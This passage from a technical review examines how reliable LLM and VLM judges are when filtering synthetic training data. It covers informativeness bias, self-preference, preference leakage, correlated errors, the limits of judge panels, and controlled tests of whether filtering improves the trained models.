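Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes harm judges' performance more than rewording does, but their results call for caution. On PERSUADE, judges did about as badly on exact copies of the essays as on reformatted ones, so their low scores there may have little to do with layout. On FORTRESS, rewording did more harm than any layout change. Most tests also used only about ten examples per judge.

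The label flips are more worrying for filtering, because a judge that misses a reversal in meaning can't reliably remove bad answers. The judges gave the expected verdict on only half of the reversed FORTRESS answers.

The tool also edits records of AI agents at work. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of 16 planted violations, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 4 of 16 acceptable records. The other two judges were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. No judge was best on every test, but Llama 4 Maverick was generally the most reliable and the cheapest. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results are a poor guide to the newest judges, but the tests can be run on any model.

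### Detailed answers that contradict the image

A VLM judge can receive an image and still base its decision mainly on the text. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two sets of answer pairs that people had already compared, one with 7,756 pairs and the other with 1,247.

In the first test, which removed the images, GPT-4o's agreement with people on the larger set fell only from 66.5% to 65.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 66.9% to 64.9%. No model in this test lost more than 3 percentage points on the larger set or 5 on the smaller one.

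The researchers suspected that the judges were rewarding informativeness, which means explanations, context and details beyond a minimal reply. They asked GPT-4o which answer in each pair was more informative, without showing it the image. People agreed with its choice for 91% and 94% of samples from the two sets. The researchers then split the pairs by whether people had preferred the more informative answer.

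| Judge (larger set) | All pairs | People preferred the more informative answer | People preferred the less informative answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 79.9% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3% | 82.2% | 29.3% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 59.2% | 68.6% | 39.1% |

Every judge did worse than chance in the last column. The overall scores look acceptable because people preferred the less informative answer in only 32% of pairs. If that share were 50%, GPT-4o's overall score would be about 56%.

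One question asked for a park's name, which the image didn't show. The first answer correctly said so, while the second gave a name and claimed it was inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name. When the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it correctly answered that the image didn't show the name.

This bias would make a dataset more detailed and less accurate. If a pipeline generated two answers per image and kept the one GPT-4o chose, it would keep the more informative answer about 82% of the time at the measured rates, although people preferred that answer in only 68% of pairs.

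Length explains only part of the effect. The researchers lengthened the shorter answers to within five words of the longer ones, without adding information. This narrowed the gap between GPT-4o's two accuracy rates from 59.0 to 44.6 percentage points.

The split may exaggerate the problem somewhat because it assumes that people who preferred the less informative answer did so for its accuracy, when some may have found it clearer. People also made mistakes, and the researchers corrected many of their labels before testing the judges.

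A simple remedy is to have the judge answer the question first and use its answer as a reference. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the difficult pairs to 31.8%, but the judge also began to reject correct details that its own answer had left out, and its overall accuracy fell slightly.

Zou and colleagues propose BIRCH, in which the judge first corrects both answers using the image, removing or explaining unsupported claims, and merges them into one reference text. The judge then compares the original answers with that text. Because the reference covers the details in both answers, the judge is less likely to penalise a correct one.

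BIRCH raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 66.5% to 75.8% and its accuracy on the difficult pairs from 26.3% to 45.3%. Other models also improved, but the five with published breakdowns reached only 44% to 52% on those pairs, close to chance. The method roughly doubles the judging time, and mistakes can remain after the correction step. In one example, the judge failed to correct "5.2 million" to 5,200 million, so the wrong figure entered the reference.

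### Invented details in scientific figures

A judge that scores one description at a time can have a similar weakness. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) compared a GPT-4o judge with people on 120 descriptions that four models wrote of 30 charts. The judge had the chart, an expert description and a checklist. The table shows how many descriptions contained each type of error, according to the people and the judge.

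| Error | People | Judge | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| Missing visual features | 11 | 110 | 11 |
| Missing statement of the chart's purpose | 1 | 79 | 1 |
| Incorrect number | 55 | 80 | 47 |
| Any accuracy error | 90 | 118 | 90 |

The judge caught 2 of the 30 descriptions with invented content, a recall of 7%, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 2% to 21%. It may have recorded some of the invented content it missed as another kind of accuracy error, but that would be little help to a filter because it flagged accuracy errors in almost every description. The judge was much better at finding incorrect numbers, with a recall of 85%, although 41% of its flags for them were false alarms.

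The judge therefore penalised omissions heavily and mostly overlooked invented details. A generator could score well by mentioning every item on the checklist, including items that the chart doesn't show. To prevent this, a developer can check each claim against the image separately and give omissions their own, smaller penalty.

The judge, GPT-4o, gave scores that were 15 points too low on average, on a scale of 100. Its scores were 25.6 points too low for GPT-5.2's descriptions but only 9.4 points too low for those from the much weaker Gemma 3 27B. Adding 15 points to every score would not correct that difference, and a fixed cutoff would reject too many of the better model's descriptions. GPT-4o was released in 2024, so newer judges may do better.

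### Right choices for wrong reasons

Checking a judge's verdicts can miss faulty reasoning. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, trained a small VLM judge on its own explanations. They created pairs of answers in which they expected one to be better, then kept the explanations that led the judge to choose it. To reduce position bias, they required the judge to choose correctly with the answers in both orders.

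Judge models sometimes choose the correct answer but give an explanation that misses the error in the other one. In one pair of transcriptions of a long number, the first had an extra digit. The judge correctly chose the second, but its explanation praised the description of the font and layout and never mentioned the digit. In another pair, one answer described a red bus as blue. An early version of the judge called both answers accurate and chose the correct one because it was more detailed.

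An ordinary audit would count these judgments as successes, but the same judge would probably fail if the incorrect answer were the more detailed one. Lin and colleagues suggest that such cases may help explain why training worked less well on pairs built from known correct answers than on pairs built from the model's most common answers. The second method also produced more training examples, which explains part of the difference.

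A developer can test whether a judge prefers an answer for the right reason by making the two answers differ only in what should matter. If the judge prefers a correct transcription that also describes the font, the developer can add the font description to the wrong transcription and run the comparison again. Reading the judge's explanations also helps, but a sensible explanation doesn't prove that the model based its choice on it.

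### Questions the judge cannot answer

A judge model can identify a clear, polite answer without being able to determine whether it is correct. Norman and colleagues compared their judges on MT-Bench, which measures human preferences, and JudgeBench, which has 350 items with objectively correct labels, including mathematics and programming problems.

| Judge | Agreement on MT-Bench | Agreement on JudgeBench | Kappa on JudgeBench |
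|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% | 0.28 |

The three judges perform almost identically on MT-Bench but differ greatly on JudgeBench, where random guessing would get about half the items right. A likely reason is that a judge has to solve a problem, or at least check the solution, to identify the correct answer. Otherwise it has to rely on clues such as detail and fluency. The study didn't test whether each judge could solve the problems itself, so it can't confirm this explanation.

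Judges may also fail to recognise when they lack the necessary information. Oamen and colleagues blurred one label in each of 228 charts until it was unreadable, then asked models about it. GPT-5.2 gave a specific answer 96% of the time and acknowledged the problem only 8% of the time (some replies did both), while Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged it 71% of the time. A judge that makes up the text of an unreadable label may also accept text that another model has made up.

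Before using a judge, a developer can have it answer a sample of the questions without seeing the stored answers. If the judge does badly on a topic, the developer can give it trusted reference answers for that topic, check results with a calculation or program, or send those records to a stronger model or a person.

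## What happens when the judge is related to the model that wrote the data?

In many pipelines, the model that writes the examples, or a close relative, also judges some of them. In *LLaDA-Image*, the same model does both. This can weaken a filter in three ways. The judge may favour its own output beyond what quality explains (self-preference). It may favour models trained on its own output or on a relative's (preference leakage). It may also make the same mistakes as the generator and so pass them as correct (correlated errors).

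A judge and a generator can have correlated errors even if the judge doesn't prefer the generator's writing. Suppose both learned from the web that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The generator writes this as an answer, and the judge passes it because it would have answered the same way. The judge would also pass the claim if a person or an unrelated model had written it, so hiding the author's name or rewriting the answer in another style would not change the result.

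### Do judges favour their own text?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models could recognise their own news summaries and tended to favour them. Models that were better at recognising their own text favoured it more strongly.

When a judge chooses its own summary, the result is hard to interpret, since a strong model's summary may be the better one. Later studies therefore counted only cases in which the judge voted for its own answer even though that answer was wrong or worse.

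In January 2026, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argued that even this count overstates the bias. If a judge got a question wrong, the question is probably hard for it, so it may also struggle to compare two answers to it. Their control measures that difficulty. They take a pair in which the judge's own inferior answer faces a better one, and record the probability *s*<sub>own</sub> that the judge votes for its own. They then swap in an inferior answer from another model, leave the rest of the pair unchanged, and record the new probability *s*<sub>other</sub>. Self-preference is the difference:

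Δ = *s*<sub>own</sub> − *s*<sub>other</sub>.

The table shows some of the results for MMLU's exam questions, news summaries and AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests.

| Judge and task | Examples | Votes for own inferior answer | Votes for another model's inferior answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 145 | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval | 2,261 | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 |
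| Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU | 50 | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 324 | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 59 | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured the older way exceeded the control. That figure is a share of the measured bias, not of judges or verdicts. If a judge voted for its own inferior answers 40% of the time and the average applied to it, about 36 of those 40 points would have gone to another model's inferior answers too. Only about 4 points would be self-preference. (The paper's abstract words the other 89.6% differently, but its introduction and conclusion both support this reading.)

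The average combines judges with very different results. Half of the experiments lost statistical significance, but on MMLU the difference grew with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter model to 19.3 for the largest. Larger models get fewer questions wrong, so their figures are based on fewer examples.

On the kind of news summaries used in the 2024 study, the effect reversed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 voted for their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than for another model's. This may reflect the control more than the judges. The control ensures that both summaries lost to the same reference, but one could still be worse than the other, and the summaries that replaced GPT-4's came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3.

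A judge may also vote for its own wrong answer because it makes the same mistake twice. If it wrongly calculates 12 while writing, it may calculate 12 again while judging, and so prefer its own answer to another model's wrong answer of 9. To test this, the researchers repeated the analysis using only replacements with the same wrong answer as the judge's. They report consistent results, though with more uncertainty.

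The control is only partly reassuring for a filter. Every judge in the table gave more than a third of its votes to its own inferior answers, and a bad record does the same harm regardless of why the filter kept it. But if the problem is mostly that the questions are hard for the judge, replacing it with an equally weak judge from another company won't help much.

### Some judges disfavour their own answers

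Yang, Hu and colleagues (April 2026) instead compared answers of roughly equal quality in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval prompts, and two others, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

Each of the 20 models then judged such pairs in both orders. The team counted how often a model chose its own answer both times, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the model chose a given answer both times when neither answer was its own.

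LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to zero. The average was only +1.7 percentage points, which describes almost none of the individual models.

A result near zero doesn't always mean that a judge is fair. Llama 3.2 3B almost always changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, so the rate at which it chose its own answer both times and its baseline were both 0.7%. The two scoring models also differed by 0.54 points on average for the same answer, more than twice the 0.25 margin used to define equal quality, so some judges that appear to favour or disfavour themselves may just have picked the better answer.

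The team also tested a method in which the judge chooses the better of two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity in turn, instead of scoring each answer separately. The answer chosen on most of the five criteria wins. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. A reduction of that size would shrink a 31-point bias to about 21 points, so the most biased judges would still be poor choices for filtering their own output.

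### Telling the judge who wrote it

If models recognise their own writing by its style, removing the style should remove the effect. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) tested this by having ten models choose story ingredients instead of writing. Each model made 30 selections of 20 ingredients from a list of 200 one-sentence ideas for events, characters, settings and styles. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one.

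Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average, but some models had made selections that nearly every judge rated highly. The researchers adjusted for this and for each judge's strictness, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. The remaining effect was 0.003 points, compared with 0.18 when those two judges were included. In a further analysis, the researchers kept all ten judges and let the effect vary between them. They found no significant average effect but large differences between judges, much as Yang and colleagues did.

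Labels had a much clearer effect on scores. The team took selections that a judge had scored about equally and presented them again, describing them either as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. The average score was about 4.9 with the first label and 4.5 with the second, regardless of the selection's actual source. With a cutoff of 4.7, an average selection would pass if labeled as the judge's own but fail if attributed to another model.

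All ten judges scored selections higher when told that the selections were their own. Compared with their scores for unlabelled selections, six judges raised the scores of "their own" selections and lowered those of others. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised the scores of "their own" selections, while GPT-5.5 only lowered those of others.

The effect was smaller in a second test with research proposals, at 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for the overall score. The "own" label lowered feasibility scores by 0.1 points in that test, so it doesn't raise every score.

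Such labels can enter a pipeline by accident. If a script asks a model for an answer and then adds "now rate your answer" in the same conversation, the prompt identifies the judge as the author. Starting a new conversation and removing model names from the record takes almost no effort.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour text written by a model that learned from it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, first described this effect in February 2025. They distinguish three ways in which a judge and a generator can be related:

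- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because developers built it by fine-tuning the other model or trained it on the other's output.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The team fine-tuned a small "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against one another on two public sets of questions.

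The leakage score compares the win rates that two judges give the same student. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of its comparisons when GPT-4o is the judge but 40% when Gemini is. The mean is 50%, and 60% is 20% above that. The score averages this excess over both students. With the same 50% mean, a score of 23.6% corresponds to win rates of roughly 62% with the related judge and 38% with the other.

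| Models that wrote the data and judged the students | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both pairs with large scores include Gemini. The near-zero score for GPT-4o and Llama doesn't show that they are unbiased, because the method only detects differences between two judges. If both favour the same style of answer, each would favour the other's student about as much as its own, and the score would still be near zero.

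The team then varied the relationship, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relationship between judge and generator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator is a student of the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator is a student of the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

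The two inheritance rows matter most to developers who use open models to write data. A generator that learned from GPT-4o can pass the judge's preferences on to a new student almost in full, even though GPT-4o wrote none of the student's training examples. Developers often don't disclose what their models learned from, so someone choosing a judge may not be able to check that it is independent. The low score in the last row may partly reflect older, weaker judges rather than a more distant relationship.

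When asked whether a text came from their own student model, the judges did about as well as guessing. But a small classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the texts carried traces of their origin. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

Leakage was weakest for mathematical questions and stronger for open-ended ones such as writing. It was much weaker, at 5.2%, when the large models chose between existing answers instead of writing them. Filtering is closer to choosing than to writing, so a judge probably passes on less of its style than a generator does, although choosing between two answers differs from applying a threshold.

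The clearest danger comes after filtering, when a developer tests whether the new data helped. If GPT-4o wrote the data and also judges the trained model against its rivals, part of the measured improvement may be leakage.

### The same wrong answers

Even unrelated models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models on the smaller leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

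At these rates, a filter can let many errors through. Suppose a generator gets 200 of 1,000 four-option questions wrong, and the judge also gets 100 of those 200 wrong. A filter that keeps a record when the judge's answer matches the stored one would keep about 33 wrong answers at the chance rate and 60 at the measured rate.

The judge would also reject correct answers to questions it gets wrong itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated that of stronger ones. A filter with a weak judge could therefore discard some of the best answers from a strong generator, especially on hard questions.

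Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. One reason may be that the questions an accurate model still gets wrong tend to have a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key, in which case one third is too low a baseline.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question attracts a particular wrong answer. The pairs shared more errors than these estimates predicted.

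They also tried to predict which pairs of models would make the same errors. A file-compression program needs less space for two texts if they share patterns, so the researchers measured similarity by compressing the models' answers to unrelated open-ended prompts, adjusting for how often each character occurred. The least similar pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167, where 0 is chance). The measure could help a developer choose a second judge without labelled data, but the relationship was modest, and even the least similar pairs shared errors.

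Shared errors can be even more common in specialised fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Models' confidence may not reveal these errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes GPT-4.1 and Claude models giving the same wrong answers to science questions with high confidence, though the sample was very small.

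### How much a panel of judges adds

A common response is to ask several judges and follow the majority. Suppose three judges each make the right keep-or-drop decision 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the three always make identical errors, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as one judge, but takes three times as many judge calls.

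Asking the same model repeatedly can come close to the second case. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), leading models answered each question from the American law school admission test five times. When they were wrong, they usually gave the same wrong answer all five times. For GPT-5, using the majority answer instead of the first one corrected the answers to only 18 of 1,037 questions.

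A simple model covers the cases in between. Suppose the three judges act as one on a share ρ of records and decide independently on the rest. The majority's accuracy is then

0.8ρ + 0.896(1 − ρ).

In this model, ρ is also the correlation between any two judges' errors.

| Error correlation ρ | Majority is right | Unanimous verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 98.5% |
| 0.2 | 87.7% | 92.5% |
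| 0.56 | 84.2% | 85.4% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The last column matters to developers who keep a record only if every judge approves it. About 1 unanimous verdict in 65 would be wrong with independent judges, compared with about 1 in 7 at a correlation of 0.56.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the 0.56 on 400 pairs of answers judged by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two independent judges each had an error rate of 8%, both would be wrong on 640 of 100,000 records. At 7.7 times that rate, the number rises to about 4,900. The majority vote of the three judges was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than a single judge.

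Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts a panel of *k* judges with average correlation *r* into an equivalent number of independent ones:

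*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

*n* can't exceed 1/*r*, or about 2.6, however many judges join the panel. The formula measures how much independent information the votes contain, not how accurate the majority will be, so Kohli also compared accuracy directly. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges and 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 29 of 319 items.

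This test was unusually hard because people disagree on many of the items. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, where the questions had fixed answers, a majority vote of 15 models also did worse than the best single model, scoring 84.3% against 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a vote can't show which one.

### Choosing a remedy

The most common precaution is to use a judge from a different model family. This removes direct self-preference and should reduce leakage, but it does less to reduce shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

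A judge from a different family can also be biased towards models that resemble it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark other models' answers as right or wrong without a reference answer. Judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Qwen2.5 72B marked its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B right 71% of the time and the larger Llama 3.1 70B right 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5 7B's 41%.

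Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, but shared errors could produce much of it even if the judge has no preference for similar models. They measure similarity by how often two models give the same answer, and a judge will tend to mark an answer as right if it would have given that answer itself.

Hiding authorship is worth doing because it takes little effort, but it only removes the effect of labels. Style still identifies the author to some extent, and the evidence on rewriting text to remove it is mixed. Removing style roughly halved one leakage score in the experiments by Li and colleagues, but paraphrasing didn't help in a separate test on human-labelled pairs. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples did help, cutting their measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3. Rewriting also adds a model call per record and can introduce mistakes.

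A mixed panel works better if its members fail on different records. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models and small open models had an average correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were much less accurate. A panel of six leading and five small models was right on 91.5% of the 400 pairs, slightly less often than the three leading judges from different companies. On 300 harder pairs about safety, the mixed panel was right more often, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Both differences are small for samples of this size.

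Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026) had clearer success with a panel of VLM judges. In *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, they combined five judges built on four base models to mark the unsupported parts of answers about images. They fine-tuned most of the judges on human-marked examples, using different samples so that the judges' errors would be less alike. Text counted as unsupported if at least two judges marked it. In all four languages tested, the panel's markings matched people's better than any single judge's did.

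Requiring three votes gave worse results on the final test, probably because the human standard included text that only one of three annotators had marked as unsupported. Such text made up at least 80% of all the text marked. Adding classifiers that use a VLM's internal activity didn't improve the panel either, because they made many of the same errors as the judges.

A developer can measure shared errors before paying for a second judge. Suppose people label 400 records, and two judges are each wrong on 40 of them. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 4 records. If both are wrong on 20, the second judge disagrees with only half of the first one's mistakes. More elaborate voting rules are unlikely to make up for this, since the established methods Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one.

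Checks that need no model avoid all three effects. Roytburg and colleagues used Python problems where running the code shows which program works. When Qwen2.5 7B compared its own failing program with a working one, it picked its own 45% of the time. A test run rejects a failing program regardless of its source. Calculators, exact comparison with a trusted answer and searches for quoted text have the same advantage.

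These checks cover only part of most datasets, since no program can decide whether an essay is clear or a caption describes what matters. They can also miss a generator's errors if the material they rely on contains the same errors. For example, if a generator treats "from 1 to 10" as excluding 10 when it writes both a program and its tests, the incorrect program will pass. The tests should come from a person or another trusted source, or at least from a model that wasn't given the program.

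## Does filtering make the trained model better?

A filter can judge most records correctly and still leave a worse training set, as the extra image filter in the *MOSS-Image* project did. To find out whether a filter helps, a developer has to train models with and without it and compare them.

### What a fair test needs

Suppose a filter keeps 10,000 of 50,000 examples, and a model trained on those 10,000 beats one trained on all 50,000. The filter may have picked the best examples, or the model may do better with less data, in which case any 10,000 would have worked. The developer can tell these explanations apart by training a third model on 10,000 randomly chosen examples. Toibazar and colleagues drew such a random set but did not train a captioning model on it.

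The models also need the same amount of training. With one pass over each dataset, the model with 50,000 examples gets five times as many updates as the filtered model. If every model processes 50,000 examples in total, the filtered model trains on each of its examples five times. The random control avoids this problem too, because it is the same size as the filtered set and can follow the same schedule.

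The judge used to select the training examples should not grade the trained models. A judge that gives long answers higher scores will select them, the model will learn to write them, and the judge will then score that model highly. Tests with fixed answers avoid this, as do human raters who don't know which model wrote which answer.

One training run per dataset may not be enough to show whether filtering helps. In *Beyond Filtering*, Huang, Huo and colleagues (2024) trained the same VLM twice with identical data and settings, and the two runs' average scores on five tests differed by 2.6 points. A different training recipe and a broader set of tests cut the gap between identical runs to 0.7 points. In the first setup, a gain of 1 or 2 points after filtering could have been random variation between runs.

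### An early test of judge scores

*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) ran an early test that included a random control. The team started with Alpaca, a set of 52,002 instructions answered by an OpenAI model. ChatGPT rated the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 5, and the team kept the 9,229 examples (18%) that scored at least 4.5. They then fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on the filtered set, a random set of the same size, and the full set.

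GPT-4 preferred the filtered model's answers to those of both other models on all four sets of test prompts. OpenAI models wrote and filtered the training data and judged the answers, so some of that preference may be leakage. But three people compared the larger filtered model with the full-data model on 160 prompts, and the filtered model won 63 times, lost 33 times and tied 64 times. If the two models were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time.

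The results on tests with fixed answers were less impressive.

| Test | 7B, random | 7B, filtered | 7B, full | 13B, random | 13B, filtered | 13B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 36.9 | 38.8 | 40.9 | 45.0 | 46.1 | 47.9 |
| BBH | 31.9 | 33.8 | 33.0 | 38.6 | 38.9 | 38.7 |
| DROP | 25.9 | 26.0 | 25.9 | 33.4 | 34.4 | 33.8 |
| HumanEval | 11.6 | 12.2 | 11.7 | 15.2 | 15.9 | 15.7 |

The filtered set beat the random one in all eight comparisons, but most of the gaps were small. On HumanEval, the difference was one more program solved out of 164. On MMLU's exam questions, the full dataset did best for both model sizes. The filter probably removed some useful facts along with the poor answers. Filtering in *FineInstructions* also seemed to help open-ended answers more than factual ones.

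Models trained on 3,000 or 6,000 of the selected examples did worse than the one trained on all 9,229, though about 6,000 were enough to match the original Alpaca model. Lowering the threshold to 4.0 kept about 39,000 examples, and the model trained on them beat the one trained on the full dataset on only two of the four sets of prompts.

Later work found that a stronger model is not always a better selector. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 to summarise news, had it write summaries for about 307,000 articles, and then trained it again on selected summaries. Llama 3 wrote better summaries itself, but selecting the ones with the lowest perplexity under Llama 3 (those it predicted best) produced a model that did about as well as one trained on a random selection. Selecting by Llama 2's own perplexity worked better, possibly because it favoured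 summaries that were easy to learn from.

The weakness may be in perplexity rather than Llama 3. Peng and colleagues found that perplexity was a poor substitute for every quality criterion in *DataMan*. They also used the scores differently, sampling by quality while keeping subjects balanced so that a subject with generally low scores would not disappear.

### Filtering images and documents for pre-training

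Wang and colleagues, who had lost 22% of DataComp-Medium to dead links, built UniFilter, a small quality classifier for pre-training data. To get training examples of known quality, they had Claude 3 Sonnet write good and bad text for real images, with four levels of quality for the captions.

| Score | Caption requested from Claude |
|---|---|
| 0 | Unrelated to the image |
| 1 | Describes the image with obvious errors |
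| 2 | Gets one property wrong |
| 3 | Accurate and detailed |

The team did the same for documents that mix text and pictures, where the levels also covered writing, educational value and image placement. They took 40,000 images and 40,000 documents, each set from 10,000 clusters, to cover a wide range of subjects. The classifier joins an image encoder to a language model with half a billion parameters and outputs a single score. It processes 130 examples a second, about as many as a CLIP filter.

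UniFilter put 94.8% of held-out examples in the right category. Claude wrote almost all of these examples too, so the figure mainly measures how well UniFilter detects planted errors. Training new models is a better test of whether UniFilter helps with natural errors.

In the main test, the team trained three VLMs on the same captions plus 5 billion tokens of documents, selected differently for each model. UniFilter kept the top 15% of documents. DFN, a CLIP-based filter, removed images that matched none of the surrounding text. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of questions about images, with different numbers of solved examples in the prompt.

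| Documents | No examples | Four examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 21.1% | 43.9% | 47.4% |
| DFN | 25.2% | 45.5% | 47.4% |
| UniFilter | 28.4% | 46.2% | 50.2% |

The unfiltered model is in effect a random control, because its 5 billion training tokens are a small sample of the roughly 79 billion in the downloadable collection. All three models trained on the same number of tokens, so UniFilter's gain of 2 to 7 points comes from the choice of documents.

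It is less clear what UniFilter selected for. The documents it kept averaged 3.2 images and 1,628 text tokens, compared with 2.0 images and 843 tokens in the full collection. Some of the gain may come from the documents being longer and having more images, and training on a random sample of equally long documents would show how much.

After fine-tuning, the UniFilter model still scored higher than the DFN model, with 38.1% to 35.0% on the same five sets and 42.0% to 39.8% on MMMU, a set of exam questions with images. The team reports no fine-tuned results for the unfiltered model, so the gain from filtering documents is unknown at this stage.

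Filtering captions helped much more in another test, which trained CLIP models on 128 million image-caption pairs each, counting repeats. The average score over 38 tasks was 25.7 without filtering, 34.3 with UniFilter's top 30% of pairs and 34.5 with DFN's top 15%. Combining DFN's subset with UniFilter's top 25% gave 35.0.

### A model that got worse on unchecked data

In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (November 2026), Qi and Wang tested filtering on a different kind of data. They wanted to repair a VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, by training it on questions it got wrong. They generated 2.5 million pairs of yes-or-no questions from existing labels for photographs. The two questions in a pair differ in one detail, such as whether a car is above or below a skateboard, and have opposite answers. The pairs cover the presence, colour, position and number of objects, as well as negated statements such as "there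 is no toaster".

The model's answers disagreed with the stored labels in 22% of pairs. One of the researchers checked 100 of these disagreements and found that 45 were clear mistakes by the model, 37 had a wrong label, and 18 were ambiguous.

Searching for failures concentrates wrong labels, because a correct answer to a wrongly labelled question looks like a failure. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong labels, and the model answers all 50 correctly but gets 10% of the other 950 wrong. The search will find 145 apparent failures, about a third of them caused by wrong labels.

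Qi and Wang filtered 45,430 failures using three models as judges, Claude Sonnet 5, Seed2.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each judge answered each question from the image without seeing the stored label or the model's answer. The filter kept a pair only if at least two judges agreed with the stored label on both questions. It kept 33% of the failures, rejected 58% because the judges contradicted a label, and rejected most of the rest as ambiguous.

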